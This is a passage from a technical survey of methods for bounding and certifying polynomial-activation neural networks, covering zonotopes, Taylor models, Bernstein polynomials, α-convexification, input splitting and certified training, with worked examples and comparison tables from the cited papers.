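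The error allowances in Manino and colleagues' plots run from roughly 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. By the 1/n rule, meeting even the largest of these for ReLU on [−1, 1] would take a polynomial of degree about 14,000, but fitting already becomes numerically unstable at degrees in the hundreds. They therefore tested the original ReLU network with added errors and did not build the polynomials.

*Certified Error Analysis of Homomorphically Encrypted Neural Networks* (Kern, Manino and Sinz, 2025) introduced ZonoPoly, which computes the actual coefficients and proves tighter error bounds than LiGAR. It handles only fully connected ReLU networks and uses zonotopes to compute both the input ranges and the output difference. Replacing the zonotope ranges with those from α-CROWN, as the 2026 method does, made the proven error bound about 1.2 times smaller on a four-layer MNIST network. Changing the activation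 had a much larger effect, since the bound for a GELU network of the same size is about 9,500 times smaller than for the ReLU network.

### Limits of scale

The networks that Kern and colleagues converted have between 64 and 10,300 neurons, which is small by current standards. They trained these networks with a penalty on the size of the weights to keep the proven ranges narrow. An existing network trained without such a penalty could have much wider ranges and need polynomials of higher degree.

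The CKKS encryption scheme allows only a certain number of successive multiplications before it has to refresh the encrypted data, an operation called bootstrapping. The six-layer MNIST network already needs 72. Kern and colleagues don't use bootstrapping, and they expect loose bounds and lower accuracy on the deeper networks common in image classification. Their method can also produce polynomials with badly scaled coefficients, which reduce the precision of the encrypted calculation.

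Accuracy can also suffer on small networks if they use ReLU. Kern and colleagues report only minor losses except on the CIFAR-10 networks at degree 119. But for a ReLU network with three layers of 128 neurons that predicts positions in a database, the mean absolute error in their table rises about tenfold, from 0.000456 to 0.00483. The error of the corresponding GELU network stayed at 0.000357.

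## Methods that keep track of dependence between terms

Proven ranges and Bernstein coefficients both bound the output of a single activation, but storing only one interval per neuron loses the fact that two neurons depend on the same inputs. This is why Bern-IBP failed to certify the small squaring network even though it computed the exact range of both hidden neurons. Several methods avoid this loss by storing a formula for each neuron instead of two numbers. The formula gets longer as it passes through the network, and the program eventually has to shorten it, which brings back some of the error.

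### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes each neuron by an affine form,

c + a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + … + aₘeₘ,

where every noise symbol eᵢ stands for an unknown number between −1 and 1. The neurons share these symbols, so contributions from the same input can cancel. The form's range is c plus or minus its radius, |a₁| + … + |aₘ|.

Affine layers are exact, because a weighted sum of affine forms is another affine form. For a product, write the two factors as x₀ + X and y₀ + Y, where X and Y contain the noise symbols. Then

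(x₀ + X)(y₀ + Y) = x₀y₀ + x₀Y + y₀X + XY.

Only the last term, XY, doesn't fit the format, so the general rule replaces it with a new noise symbol whose coefficient is the radius of X times the radius of Y. A tighter rule uses the fact that squares such as e₁² lie in [0, 1] instead of [−1, 1].

In the squaring network at ε = 0.05, the inputs are x₁ = 0.05e₁ and x₂ = 1 + 0.05e₂, which gives

h₁ = 2 + 0.05e₁ + 0.1e₂ and h₂ = 2 + 0.15e₁ + 0.05e₂.

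Squaring h₁ and h₂ and substituting the results into the margin h₁² − h₂² + 1 gives 1 − 0.4e₁ + 0.2e₂ + q₁ − q₂, with q₁ in [0, 0.0225] and q₂ in [0, 0.04]. The margin is therefore at least 1 − 0.6 − 0.04 = 0.36, which proves robustness. The true minimum is 0.3925, and the best lower bound from IBP was −0.42.

For a power (c + Y)ⁿ, where Y has radius r, the program can keep the linear part cⁿ + ncⁿ⁻¹Y and put the rest into a new symbol. The rest is at most

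(|c| + r)ⁿ − |c|ⁿ − n|c|ⁿ⁻¹r.

For n = 6 and c = 1, this remainder is about 0.0015 at r = 0.01 but 57 at r = 1. Once r is much larger than |c|, the remainder is close to rⁿ, the same power law that made the IBP bounds blow up. Zonotopes remove the overestimate in the linear part, so they help most when the intervals are narrow.

These methods also need more memory. If each activation adds one new symbol, the scores of Khedr and Shoukry's degree-6 MNIST network could depend on 24,816 symbols, 784 from the pixels and 24,032 from the activations.

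### Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes

A Taylor model stores a polynomial P in the inputs, of degree at most k, and an interval I that covers everything P leaves out. To multiply two models, the program multiplies the polynomials and keeps the terms up to degree k. The new remainder is

(the discarded terms) + P₁I₂ + P₂I₁ + I₁I₂,

with each part bounded by interval arithmetic. Powers follow by repeated multiplication.

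A polynomial zonotope stores a polynomial of any degree in the noise symbols and adds separate symbols for the remainder. Multiplying polynomials with t₁ and t₂ terms can produce t₁t₂ terms, so the program turns the smallest terms into a remainder whenever the list gets too long. Without this step, the list quickly becomes unmanageable, since a polynomial of degree 4 in 784 pixels can have about 16 billion different terms.

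The function x(1 − x) on [0, 1] is a small example of the differences. Its true range is [0, 0.25]. Substituting x = 0.5 + 0.5e, with e in [−1, 1], gives 0.25 − 0.25e² because the linear terms cancel.

| Method | Result for x(1 − x) on [0, 1] |
|---|---|
| Intervals, written as x − x² | [−1, 1] |
| Intervals, written as x(1 − x) | [0, 1] |
| Zonotope, general product rule | [0, 0.5] |
| Zonotope, e² in [0, 1] | [0, 0.25] |
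| Polynomial zonotope, 0.25 − 0.25e² | [0, 0.25] |
| Bernstein coefficients 0, 0.5, 0 | [0, 0.5] |

For the squaring network, a polynomial zonotope keeps the margin exactly:

1 − 0.4e₁ + 0.2e₂ − 0.02e₁² − 0.005e₁e₂ + 0.0075e₂².

Bounding this term by term gives at least 0.375, and its smallest Bernstein coefficient is 0.3925, the true minimum.

### Repeating the quadratic

The function 4x(1 − x) maps [0, 1] onto itself, so applying it repeatedly works like a deep polynomial network with one neuron per layer. The output never leaves [0, 1], but the degree doubles each time. The table follows four ways of bounding it:

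| Applications | Degree | Intervals | Zonotope, general rule | Taylor model, k = 2 | Full polynomial, Bernstein coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | [0, 4] | [0, 2] | [0, 1] | [0, 2] |
| 2 | 4 | [−48, 16] | [−8, 8] | [−4, 4] | [−5.3, 4] |
| 3 | 8 | [−9,408, 3,136] | [−288, 288] | [−144, 128] | [−91, 72] |
| 7 (lower limit) | 128 | −4 × 10⁷² | −2 × 10⁴⁸ | −1 × 10⁴⁴ | −1 × 10³⁸ |

In 32-bit arithmetic, the first three methods all overflow at the seventh application, even though the zonotope and the Taylor model start with much tighter bounds than intervals. The remainders in these two methods grow for the same reason the intervals do. From the second application on, each application increases the zonotope's radius from R to 4(R + R²), and the R² term soon dominates.

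The method in the last column stores the exact polynomial, so it has no remainder. Its bounds are loose because of the final step, computing a range from that polynomial. For this oscillating polynomial, the Bernstein coefficients on the whole of [0, 1] grow roughly like 2 to the power of the degree. Keeping track of all dependence is therefore not enough to give tight bounds, since bounding a high-degree polynomial over a wide interval is still hard.

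The zonotope rule that places e² in [0, 1] returns exactly [0, 1] after every application. This example suits the rule unusually well because the parabola peaks at the centre of the interval. The cubic 4x³ − 3x maps [−1, 1] onto itself, but the same rule gives [−3, 3] after one application.

### Bernstein polynomials for ReLU networks

Polynomial forms can also bound networks that contain no polynomials. Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues (2022), in *BERN-NN*, describe a tool that encloses each neuron of a ReLU network between two polynomials in the network's inputs. It works through the network as follows:

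1. For an affine layer, it combines the previous polynomials. The new upper polynomial uses upper polynomials where the weight is positive and lower ones where it is negative.
2. For each neuron, it reads off the smallest and largest Bernstein coefficients to get an interval [l, u] for the input to ReLU.
3. It encloses ReLU on [l, u] between two polynomials of a chosen degree L.
4. It substitutes the neuron's polynomials into these two and continues with the next layer.

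In step 3, the Bernstein coefficients of the upper polynomial are the values of ReLU at L + 1 evenly spaced points. If the interval contains zero, this polynomial never falls below ReLU, and the largest gap is at zero. Shifting it down by that gap gives a valid lower polynomial.

In step 4, the program multiplies Bernstein polynomials. For two polynomials of degrees n and m, it multiplies the k-th coefficient of the first by C(n, k) and of the second by C(m, k), combines the two lists as in ordinary polynomial multiplication, and divides the k-th entry of the result by C(n + m, k). For x and 1 − x on [0, 1], the coefficients (0, 1) and (1, 0) combine to (0, 1, 0), and dividing by (1, 2, 1) gives (0, 0.5, 0). The program computes powers by repeated multiplication. Before adding two polynomials of different degrees, it rewrites the lower-degree one in the basis of the higher degree.

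Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues report that polynomial bounds on ReLU over [−6, 10] enclose an area of 37.5 for degree 2, 28.1 for degree 3 and 16.9 for degree 8, compared with 80 for both a triangle and a zonotope. The degree-2 and degree-3 values are easy to confirm, but the triangle and zonotope values look too high. Two parallel lines around ReLU enclose an area of 60, and the triangle whose lower edges follow ReLU encloses only 30, less than the degree-2 polynomials.

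### What grows instead of the width

Each hidden layer multiplies the degree by L, so a network with H layers, counting the output layer, ends with polynomials of degree Lᴴ⁻¹ in each input. For L = 4 and H = 5, that is 256. BERN-NN stores a coefficient for every combination of powers, so with n inputs each polynomial takes (Lᴴ⁻¹ + 1)ⁿ numbers. Even a linear function of 784 pixels would need 2⁷⁸⁴ coefficients in this format, about 10²³⁶.

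The tool can reduce the degree to 1 in each input after a fixed number of layers. This step replaces the polynomials with looser linear ones, discarding the curvature the method was designed to keep. In the published comparisons, the parameter for this step is zero, which appears to turn it off, so they don't show how much error the step adds.

*BERN-NN-IBF*, the 2024 successor to BERN-NN by Fatnassi, Feeney and colleagues, reduces memory use by storing each term of a polynomial as a list of one-variable factors. A polynomial with n inputs and t terms then needs about nt(l + 1) numbers, where l is the highest degree in any one input. In tests on random networks with five layers and 25 neurons per hidden layer, BERN-NN ran out of 10 GB of GPU memory at six inputs, while BERN-NN-IBF handled 25. With 20 GB, the limits were 8 and 47 inputs.

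The number of terms can still explode, because products multiply it. Finding the smallest and largest coefficients also still means computing every combination, although the program no longer stores them all. If all inputs are positive, Fatnassi and colleagues use a shortcut that evaluates only two points. They don't explain it in detail, and it needs care. One of their own examples is

x₁³x₂² − 30x₁x₂, with x₁ in [1, 2] and x₂ in [2, 4].

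The polynomial's first and last coefficients are −56 and −112, but it falls to about −126.5, so those two coefficients alone don't give a valid lower bound. Minimizing each term separately would give a valid bound, but it would reintroduce the dependency problem and loosen the bound to −236, compared with −136 from the full set of coefficients.

The new tool also uses a better lower polynomial for ReLU. On [−6, 10] this polynomial is x(x + 6)/16, which reduces the degree-2 enclosure from 37.5 to about 26.7. The table compares output widths, divided by the volume of the input box, on six small control networks. SIA is an older method that keeps linear bounds in terms of the inputs.

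| Network | Inputs | SIA | α-CROWN | BERN-NN | BERN-NN-IBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.55 | 3.64 | 1.44 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 2 | 9.79 | 8.57 | 9.63 | 9.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.03 | 0.74 | 1.11 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 3 | 8.55 | 15.87 | 8.92 | 7.16 |
| 5 | 3 | 53.39 | 77.73 | 54.81 | 42.75 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.80 | 3.26 | 3.45 | 2.14 |

In Fatnassi and colleagues' table, BERN-NN-IBF gives the most accurate bounds on only three of the six networks, although they write that it always did. The original BERN-NN gives looser bounds than SIA on four, but it beat SIA on all six in the 2022 comparison. The two comparisons use different measures, which may explain the reversal. The 2022 comparison averages the gap between the upper and lower polynomials over the box, while the later one uses the width of the final interval.

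The 2022 comparison also included POLAR, which uses Taylor models. POLAR's volumes were 3 to 18 times as large as SIA's, so a polynomial form does not always give tighter bounds than a linear one.

### α-convexification

Multiplicative polynomial networks allow a different approach, because their outputs are smooth functions of the input. Abad Rocamora and colleagues lower-bound the difference between two scores, g(z) = fₜ(z) − fⱼ(z), by bending it into a convex function. For an input box with limits lᵢ and uᵢ, they use

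g_α(z) = g(z) + α · the sum over i of (zᵢ − lᵢ)(zᵢ − uᵢ).

Inside the box, each added product is zero or negative, so g_α never exceeds g. If α is large enough, g_α is also convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. Gradient descent can then find this minimum, which is a lower bound on g.

For x(1 − x) on [0, 1], the second derivative is −2, so α = 1 is enough. The added term is x(x − 1), which makes g_α zero everywhere, and the lower bound of 0 is exact.

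In several dimensions, the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives, takes the place of the second derivative. The function g is convex on the box if its Hessian has no negative eigenvalue there. The added term raises every eigenvalue of the original function's Hessian by 2α, so α must be at least half the magnitude of the most negative of those eigenvalues anywhere in the box.

The looseness comes from the gap between g and g_α, which is zero at the corners and largest at the centre, where it equals α times the sum of the squared half-widths. For d inputs and an unclipped box, this maximum is αdε², so the loss shrinks quadratically with ε, as it does for centred forms. For MNIST, the loss is at most about 0.18α at ε = 0.015 and 7.8α at ε = 0.1.

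### Where α comes from

Nobody can check the Hessian at every point of the box, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues bound its entries with interval arithmetic. For a hidden unit x⁽ⁿ⁾ = (1 + wₙᵀz)x⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾, the product rule gives

Hₙ = ∇x⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾wₙᵀ + wₙ(∇x⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾)ᵀ + (1 + wₙᵀz)Hₙ₋₁,

where Hₙ is the Hessian of x⁽ⁿ⁾ and ∇ denotes the gradient. Each step multiplies intervals, just as IBP does for the network itself. The result is a lower and an upper limit for every entry of the Hessian of g.

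They build a matrix, L_H, from these limits. They fill it with the midpoint of each entry's interval, then subtract half the total width of each row's intervals from that row's diagonal entry. No Hessian in the box has an eigenvalue below the smallest eigenvalue of L_H. They set α to half the largest eigenvalue magnitude of L_H.

For colour photographs of 96 × 96 pixels, L_H would have about 764 million entries. The program avoids storing it by using the power method, which needs only matrix-vector products. Because the Hessian is a sum of simple products of weight vectors and gradients, each matrix-vector product takes time proportional to the degree, the number of inputs and the number of hidden units.

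Both numerical steps can err in the unsafe direction if they are stopped early. The power method approaches the largest eigenvalue magnitude from below, so it can make α too small. Gradient descent approaches the minimum from above, so it can make the lower bound too high. The published algorithm doesn't explicitly account for either error. The second is easy to fix because a convex function never falls below its tangent plane, so the plane's minimum over the box is a valid lower bound and is simple to compute.

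Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tested a version with a separate α for each input, computed from row sums without the power method. The single α gave tighter bounds for degrees below 5.

### Verified accuracy

Abad Rocamora and colleagues turn the bound into a complete verifier by combining it with branch and bound. The program takes the box with the lowest bound and halves its widest side. For each half, it minimizes g_α to get a lower bound and runs an attack on g to get an upper bound. It discards halves whose lower bound is positive and stops when no boxes remain or the attack finds an input with another class.

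At degree 2 the Hessian is constant, so interval arithmetic adds no error to it. The method then agrees almost perfectly with Gurobi, a commercial optimizer that can solve quadratic problems exactly. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1/255, both methods certified 277 images and found attacks on 183. The new method took 1 second on average, while Gurobi took 250 seconds.

They ran the same search on convolutional networks, using three lower bounds and a 120-second limit. The zonotope bound came from DeepT-Fast, a verifier originally built for transformers. The ceiling is the share of images on which no attack succeeded.

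| Data | Degree | ε | IBP | Zonotopes | α-convexification | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 0.015 | 0% | 91.3% | 96.3% | 96.4% |
| MNIST | 4 | 0.026 | 0% | 59.7% | 92.9% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 1/255 | 0% | 23.3% | 44.4% | 44.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 2/255 | 0% | 1.4% | 25.4% | 27.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 1/255 | 0% | 19.5% | 45.5% | 46.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 2/255 | 0% | 0.5% | 16.5% | 30.5% |
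| STL-10 | 4 | 1/255 | 0% | 14.7% | 21.7% | 21.9% |

IBP certified no images, even with splitting. α-convexification came within two or three points of the ceiling in every row except CIFAR-10 with degree 4 at 2/255, where it left 14% of the images undecided. It was much slower than zonotopes, taking 50 seconds in the first row compared with 2.3. On STL-10, a set of 96 × 96 colour photographs, it averaged about 41 minutes per image.

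The method breaks down at higher degrees. The next table covers fully connected MNIST networks:

| Degree | Hidden units | α-convexification | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 24.7% | 81.1% |
| 5 | 81 | 88.0% | 91.1% |
| 8 | 24 | 0.0% | 80.2% |
| 8 | 70 | 0.6% | 91.6% |

The verifier β-CROWN certified 62.0% and 73.5% for ReLU networks with about as many weights as the two degree-8 networks. Networks of this size can therefore be verified, so the degree is more likely to be the obstacle than the size.

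### When convexification is looser than IBP

Abad Rocamora and colleagues attribute the failure at high degree to interval errors that accumulate from layer to layer. The intervals that make IBP's bounds explode also determine α. For degrees 2 to 7 on MNIST, α-convexification was much tighter than IBP at small ε, but at high degree and large ε IBP came closer to the true minimum. Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider this harmless because attacks succeed on almost every image at perturbations that large. The degree-8 results weaken this argument, since attacks on at least one of those networks failed on more than 90% of the images, and α-convexification certified almost none of them.

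A wide interval can cause the problem even when the bounds on the second derivative are exact. On [−1, 1], the second derivative of x³ + x² − x + 1 is 6x + 2, which lies in [−4, 8], so α = 2. The minimum of g_α is then about −1.08, which is lower than both the bound of −1 from term-by-term interval evaluation and the true minimum of 0.815.

A worst-case estimate shows how the degree makes this worse. Take a single hidden unit of a degree-N network, give all its weights the same magnitude, and let every wₙᵀz range over [−ρ, ρ]. IBP limits the unit's magnitude to ρ(1 + ρ)ᴺ⁻¹. If no terms cancel in the Hessian, the loss from convexification can reach

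(N − 1)ρ²(1 + ρ)ᴺ⁻³(1 + Nρ/2).

| Degree N | ρ at which the loss reaches IBP's limit | Loss divided by IBP's limit, very wide box |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | never | 1 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 28 |

With random weights of variance 1/784, ρ is about 0.33 for an MNIST image at ε = 0.015. This is just below the threshold for degree 4 and far above the threshold for degree 8. Trained weights differ from random ones, so the close match with the measured results is partly luck, but the trend should hold.

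### Splitting the input

Smaller input boxes help every method. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, call a bounding method convergent if the gap between its lower and upper bounds shrinks to zero as the box does. Interval arithmetic has this property, so even plain IBP gives a complete verifier if the input box is halved repeatedly. Bounds of −∞ don't change this in principle, because on a small enough box every interval in the network stays close to a finite value. The exception is a true margin of exactly zero, which no amount of splitting can distinguish from a slightly negative one.

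For the cubic on [−1, 1], one cut at zero is enough to find the exact minimum if the program recalculates α for each half. The cubic is convex on [0, 1], so the bound there is the exact minimum, 0.815. The bound on [−1, 0] is 0.911, which is higher, so the program can discard that half. Abad Rocamora and colleagues calculate α only once per problem, which saves time but makes the early bounds looser. With α still at 2, the bound on [0, 1] is 0.343.

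Splitting works poorly on images because they have too many inputs. Halving one pixel's range removes three quarters of that pixel's share of the loss αdε², or about 0.1% of the total for MNIST. Reducing the loss by 1% throughout the box requires halving 11 pixels, which creates 2,048 boxes. Reducing it by 10% requires halving 105 pixels, which creates about 4 × 10³¹ boxes. Some boxes need no further cuts, and recalculating α would help, but neither changes the scale of the problem. On images, splitting mainly settles cases in which the first bound was already close.

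Verifiers for ReLU networks often split on hidden neurons, treating positive and negative inputs as separate cases. The ReLU is linear in each case, so its approximation error disappears. A polynomial activation has no point that divides it into linear pieces. Splitting its input interval, as BernBRS does for Bernstein activations, still tightens the enclosure, but the activation stays curved on both sides of the split.

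With few inputs, splitting can give useful results even if some boxes never get a good bound. Boetius and colleagues add up the probability of the boxes where they have proved a property, and separately the probability of the boxes where they have disproved it. The first total is a lower limit on the probability that the property holds, and one minus the second is an upper limit. An undecided box only widens the gap between these limits. On a robustness benchmark built from aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, their program took 21 seconds on average, while an earlier tool took 33 minutes.

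## Training networks whose bounds stay small

Tighter bounding methods leave the network unchanged, whereas training can aim for weights that keep the intervals below the growth threshold. Above that threshold, each polynomial layer widens the intervals by a larger factor than the previous layer did. Polynomials make even ordinary training unstable, for much the same reason that they make bounds blow up.

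### Exploding gradients and escaping activations

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the derivative of the error with respect to that weight. By the chain rule, computing the gradient involves multiplying the derivatives of all the layers between the weight and the output. The derivative of xⁿ is nxⁿ⁻¹. For L such activations in a row, connected by weights of 1, the output is x to the power nᴸ, and its derivative is nᴸ times x to the power (nᴸ − 1). With three activations of degree 6, this is 216x²¹⁵, which is about 1.7 × 10¹¹ at x = 1.1 and 3 × 10⁻⁸ at x = 0.9.

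The values themselves can also grow until they overflow. Garimella, Jha and Reagen (2021), in *Sisyphus*, tried to replace every ReLU in a range of image classifiers with low-degree polynomials. They first fitted polynomials of degree 2 to 9 to ReLU and put them into trained networks without retraining. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of VGG16, a 16-layer network, fell from 92.78% to 13.31%. Accuracy was still 87.57% on the images that did not cause overflow, so about 85% of the images must have caused it. They call this the "escaping activation" problem.

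They then trained networks with squaring activations one layer at a time, so that each layer approximated the corresponding layer of a ReLU network. An 11-layer network trained this way reached 82.19% accuracy, compared with 90.46% for ReLU. On VGG16, however, training diverged because small errors in early layers grew in later ones.

Rescaling each activation's inputs by their minimum and maximum in the current batch made training stable on every network. But for new images, the network had to use stored running averages of those limits, and some values fell outside the range again. A 32-layer network reached only 56.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.72% for ReLU. The running averages are not proven limits, whereas the stored ranges in Khedr and Shoukry's Bernstein networks are.

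*Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions* claims to be the first to train deep polynomial networks to high accuracy without escaping activations. It mentions an earlier approach that exploding gradients kept from training networks deeper than 18 layers, even at degree 2.

### What the Bernstein gradient limit guarantees

Khedr and Shoukry limit the derivative of a degree-n Bernstein activation to 2n max|c|, where c are the coefficients. This limit should be divided by the length of the stored range, and it holds only while the input stays inside that range. The corrected limit grows only linearly with the degree. They also prove that the activation's derivative with respect to any single coefficient is at most 1.

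These limits cover one activation, and the chain rule multiplies many of them. Let R be the difference between a neuron's largest and smallest coefficients. Neighbouring coefficients differ by at most R, so moving the input by a fraction p of its stored range moves the output by at most npR. The length of the next layer's stored range is the sum of |w|R over its inputs, so its input moves by at most a fraction np of that range. This fraction can therefore grow by a factor of up to n per layer, or nᴸ over L layers. For five layers of degree n = 6, the factor is 7,776. Gradients can still grow exponentially with depth, but not doubly exponentially.

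For the same reason, smaller weights alone don't help. Halving a layer's weights and biases also halves its stored ranges, so the activations return exactly the same values. Khedr and Shoukry suggest penalizing large coefficients to control the gradients. In a hidden layer, this penalty flattens one activation but shortens the next layer's ranges, which makes the next activation steeper. The penalty probably improves certification only if it changes the shape of the activations, not just their scale.

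### Initial weights and a penalty on width

In networks without such rescaling, the size of the weights matters directly. Shi and colleagues choose the initial weights of a ReLU network so that the average interval width stays constant from layer to layer. Since each layer with m inputs multiplies that width by m/2 times the mean absolute weight, Gaussian weights with standard deviation σ keep it constant if

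(m/2) · √(2/π) σ = 1, which gives σ = √(2π)/m.

For m = 512 this is about 0.0049, a ninth of the common choice of 1/√m. With Xavier initialization, a widely used default, each layer multiplies the width by √m/4, which reaches 45 in the largest layer they consider.

The factor of one half applies only to ReLU. For a polynomial activation with slope s around the values that occur, and intervals narrow enough that the higher powers are negligible, the corresponding choice is σ = √(π/2)/(ms). For y + y⁶ near zero, s = 1, so the average row sum of absolute weights is 1 instead of 18. An input radius of 0.1 then grows by about 10⁻⁶ per layer, whereas with a row sum of 18 it overflowed in the third layer.

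However, a weighted sum of 512 independent inputs of typical size 1 now has typical size 0.055, so five layers shrink the signal by a factor of about 1.9 million while the interval width stays the same. Shi and colleagues warn that their initialization can reduce the variance of the outputs and harm early training. They add batch normalization, which rescales each layer's values to a standard spread but can widen the intervals again.

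They also penalize wide intervals during the early part of training. If d₀ is the average width at the input and dᵢ the average width at layer i, the penalty for that layer is proportional to

max(0, τ − d₀/dᵢ), with τ between 0 and 1.

The penalty is zero until dᵢ exceeds d₀/τ, and it never exceeds τ, even for a width of 10³⁰. But at such widths d₀/dᵢ hardly changes with the weights, so the gradient is almost zero and the penalty cannot shrink a bound that has already blown up. Penalizing the logarithm of the width would avoid this, as long as the width is finite.

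On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the new initialization did not help by itself. After 160 epochs (passes through the training data), it left 67.63% of images uncertified, compared with 67.01% for the default. When the width penalty and a penalty that balances ReLU states were added, the new initialization left 65.58% uncertified and the default left 66.34%.

### Lipschitz control for multiplicative networks

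A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. If every class score has Lipschitz constant at most K in the maximum norm, changing each pixel by up to ε changes a score by at most Kε and the gap between two scores by at most 2Kε. A correct prediction is therefore certified if its score exceeds every other score by more than 2Kε.

Zhu, Latorre and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling the Complexity and Lipschitz Constant improves polynomial nets*, derive such a constant for multiplicative networks. They write a network of degree k as

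f(z) = C (U₁z ∗ U₂z ∗ … ∗ U_k z),

where ∗ multiplies element by element. An extra input that always equals 1 can supply the constants in the factors. For inputs between −1 and 1, they prove that

K ≤ k ‖C‖ ‖U₁‖ ‖U₂‖ … ‖U_k‖,

where ‖U‖ is the largest row sum of absolute weights in U. The factor k comes from the product rule, which gives one term for each factor that it differentiates. At degree 10, the limit is 10 if all the row sums are 1 and 20,480 if they are all 2.

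Limiting the row sums also limits the IBP bounds. For any box inside the input domain, the interval for each factor lies between −r and r, where r is the factor's row sum. If no row sum exceeds 1, the interval for the product stays between −1 and 1 at any degree.

Zhu and colleagues enforce a chosen limit by projecting the rows of each matrix back onto it every ten training steps. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, this barely changed the clean accuracy of a degree-10 network (from 88.48% to 88.72%). Its accuracy under a 20-step attack at ε = 0.1 rose from 1.94% to 47.94%.

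These results measure accuracy under an attack that was probably too weak, and they don't certify robustness. A one-step attack with the same budget reduced accuracy further, to 44.71%, although 20 steps should reduce it at least as much. The best results came from intermediate limits on the row sums, so a very strict limit reduces accuracy.

### Putting the bound into the loss

Certified training optimizes the bounds directly. For each image, the program computes the worst scores that the bounds allow, with the correct class as low and the other classes as high as possible, and applies the usual classification loss to them. Khedr and Shoukry minimize

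(1 − λ) · (loss on the ordinary scores) + λ · (loss on the worst-case scores),

where λ is between 0 and 1.

Huge bounds make this loss unusable. If the margin bound is −10²⁰, the worst-case loss is about 10²⁰, because the usual loss, cross-entropy, grows in proportion to a wrong class's lead. One such image can outweigh all the others in its batch. A bound of −∞ makes the loss infinite and can turn the gradients into NaN, and a single update may then ruin every weight. Starting with a small λ doesn't prevent this, since any positive multiple of infinity is infinite, and even λ = 0 gives 0 × ∞, which is NaN.

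A warm-up avoids this by training on the ordinary loss first, then raising ε gradually from zero. At ε = 0 the bounds equal the network's output, and training can tighten the intervals as ε grows. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier method that used 900 of its 2,000 epochs for warm-up. They got slightly better certified results with 160 epochs in total. When Nurlanov and colleagues removed the ε schedule, accuracy and robustness fell for every method they tested.

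A polynomial network trained with plain IBP probably needs an especially cautious ε schedule, because a small increase in ε can push a layer past the growth threshold. A sensible precaution would be to check for non-finite bounds before every update and reduce ε when they appear.

Nurlanov and colleagues also propose choosing ε separately for each image. Their program finds the largest ε, up to a fixed maximum, at which IBP still certifies the image, and trains at that value. At that ε the margin bound is zero or positive, so it cannot be a huge negative number. On CIFAR-10 at 75% clean accuracy, this raised the average certified ε from 9% to 18% of the maximum. The method could suit polynomial networks, although the search itself might produce infinite bounds.

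### Certified training of Bernstein networks

Khedr and Shoukry put Bern-IBP bounds into the loss. These bounds don't compound as plain IBP bounds do, and the training didn't use an ε schedule. It started with 10 epochs of ordinary training on MNIST or 20 on CIFAR-10, then raised λ linearly, usually for 100 epochs in total. The table compares certified accuracy with the ReLU results they took from a survey:

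| Network | Degree, MNIST | Bernstein, MNIST ε = 0.3 | ReLU | Degree, CIFAR-10 | Bernstein, CIFAR-10 ε = 8/255 | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 2 hidden layers | 4 | 31% | 25% | 3 | 28% | 27% |
| Dense, 3 hidden layers | 8 | 57% | 54% | 3 | 26% | 25% |
| Dense, 7 hidden layers | 10 | 51% | 22% | 10 | 31% | 30% |
| CNNa | 10 | 82% | 88% | 12 | 31% | 34% |
| CNNb | 4 | 77% | 85% | 8 | 37% | 35% |
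| CNNc | 2 | 72% | 87% | 7 | 32% | 38% |

The 51% is striking because seven layers of degree 10 can reach a total degree of ten million. But most of the 29-point lead over ReLU comes from the poor result of the deep ReLU network, which certified only 22%, compared with 54% for the shallower ReLU network. The Bernstein result fell by six points.

Across all the perturbation sizes tested, including the smaller ones (0.1 and 2/255), the dense Bernstein networks did better than the ReLU networks in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other. The convolutional Bernstein networks did better in two, tied in two and did worse in eight. Bernstein activations therefore seem to help where ReLU networks are hard to train, but not generally. The polynomial degree differs from network to network, so the table can't show how much degree matters.

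The ReLU figures come from a survey by Li, Xie and Li, first published in 2020, and better ReLU results already existed when the Bernstein results came out. Shi and colleagues certified 89.18% of MNIST images at ε = 0.4 with a seven-layer convolutional network. Those certificates also hold at 0.3, where the best Bernstein network reached 82%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their best result was 34.97%, slightly below the best Bernstein result of 37%. Khedr and Shoukry say in the 2024 version they don't claim the best results in the field, which usually require much longer training with elaborate schedules.

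Weak baselines are a common problem in this field. *CTBENCH* (2024) retrained many methods under the same conditions and found that newer methods had a considerably smaller advantage once the older ones were properly tuned. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) tuned four methods for both clean and certified accuracy and found that none was best in every setting. Two of the strongest were SABR, which propagates a smaller box placed near an adversarial example, and MTL-IBP, which mixes an attack loss with an IBP loss. On one benchmark, however, plain IBP was the best choice for high clean accuracy. SABR's smaller boxes might keep a polynomial network below the threshold during training, but certifying the full box would still require a good bound.

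### The cost in accuracy

Shi and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network classified only 48.94% of unperturbed images correctly, while Garimella and colleagues' ordinary ReLU baselines reached up to 93.21%. Nurlanov and colleagues attribute much of this kind of accuracy loss to excessive regularization. *CTBENCH* likewise found that reducing regularization carefully is crucial, especially at large ε.

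Polynomial networks can also become nearly linear despite their high degree. For |y| ≤ 0.1, the sixth power in y + y⁶ changes the result by at most 0.001%, so a network that keeps its values in that range is practically linear. At y = 0.7, the sixth power adds about 17%, but the slope is about 2, so narrow intervals roughly double in width. Halving the next layer's weights would cancel this growth but also halve the signal.
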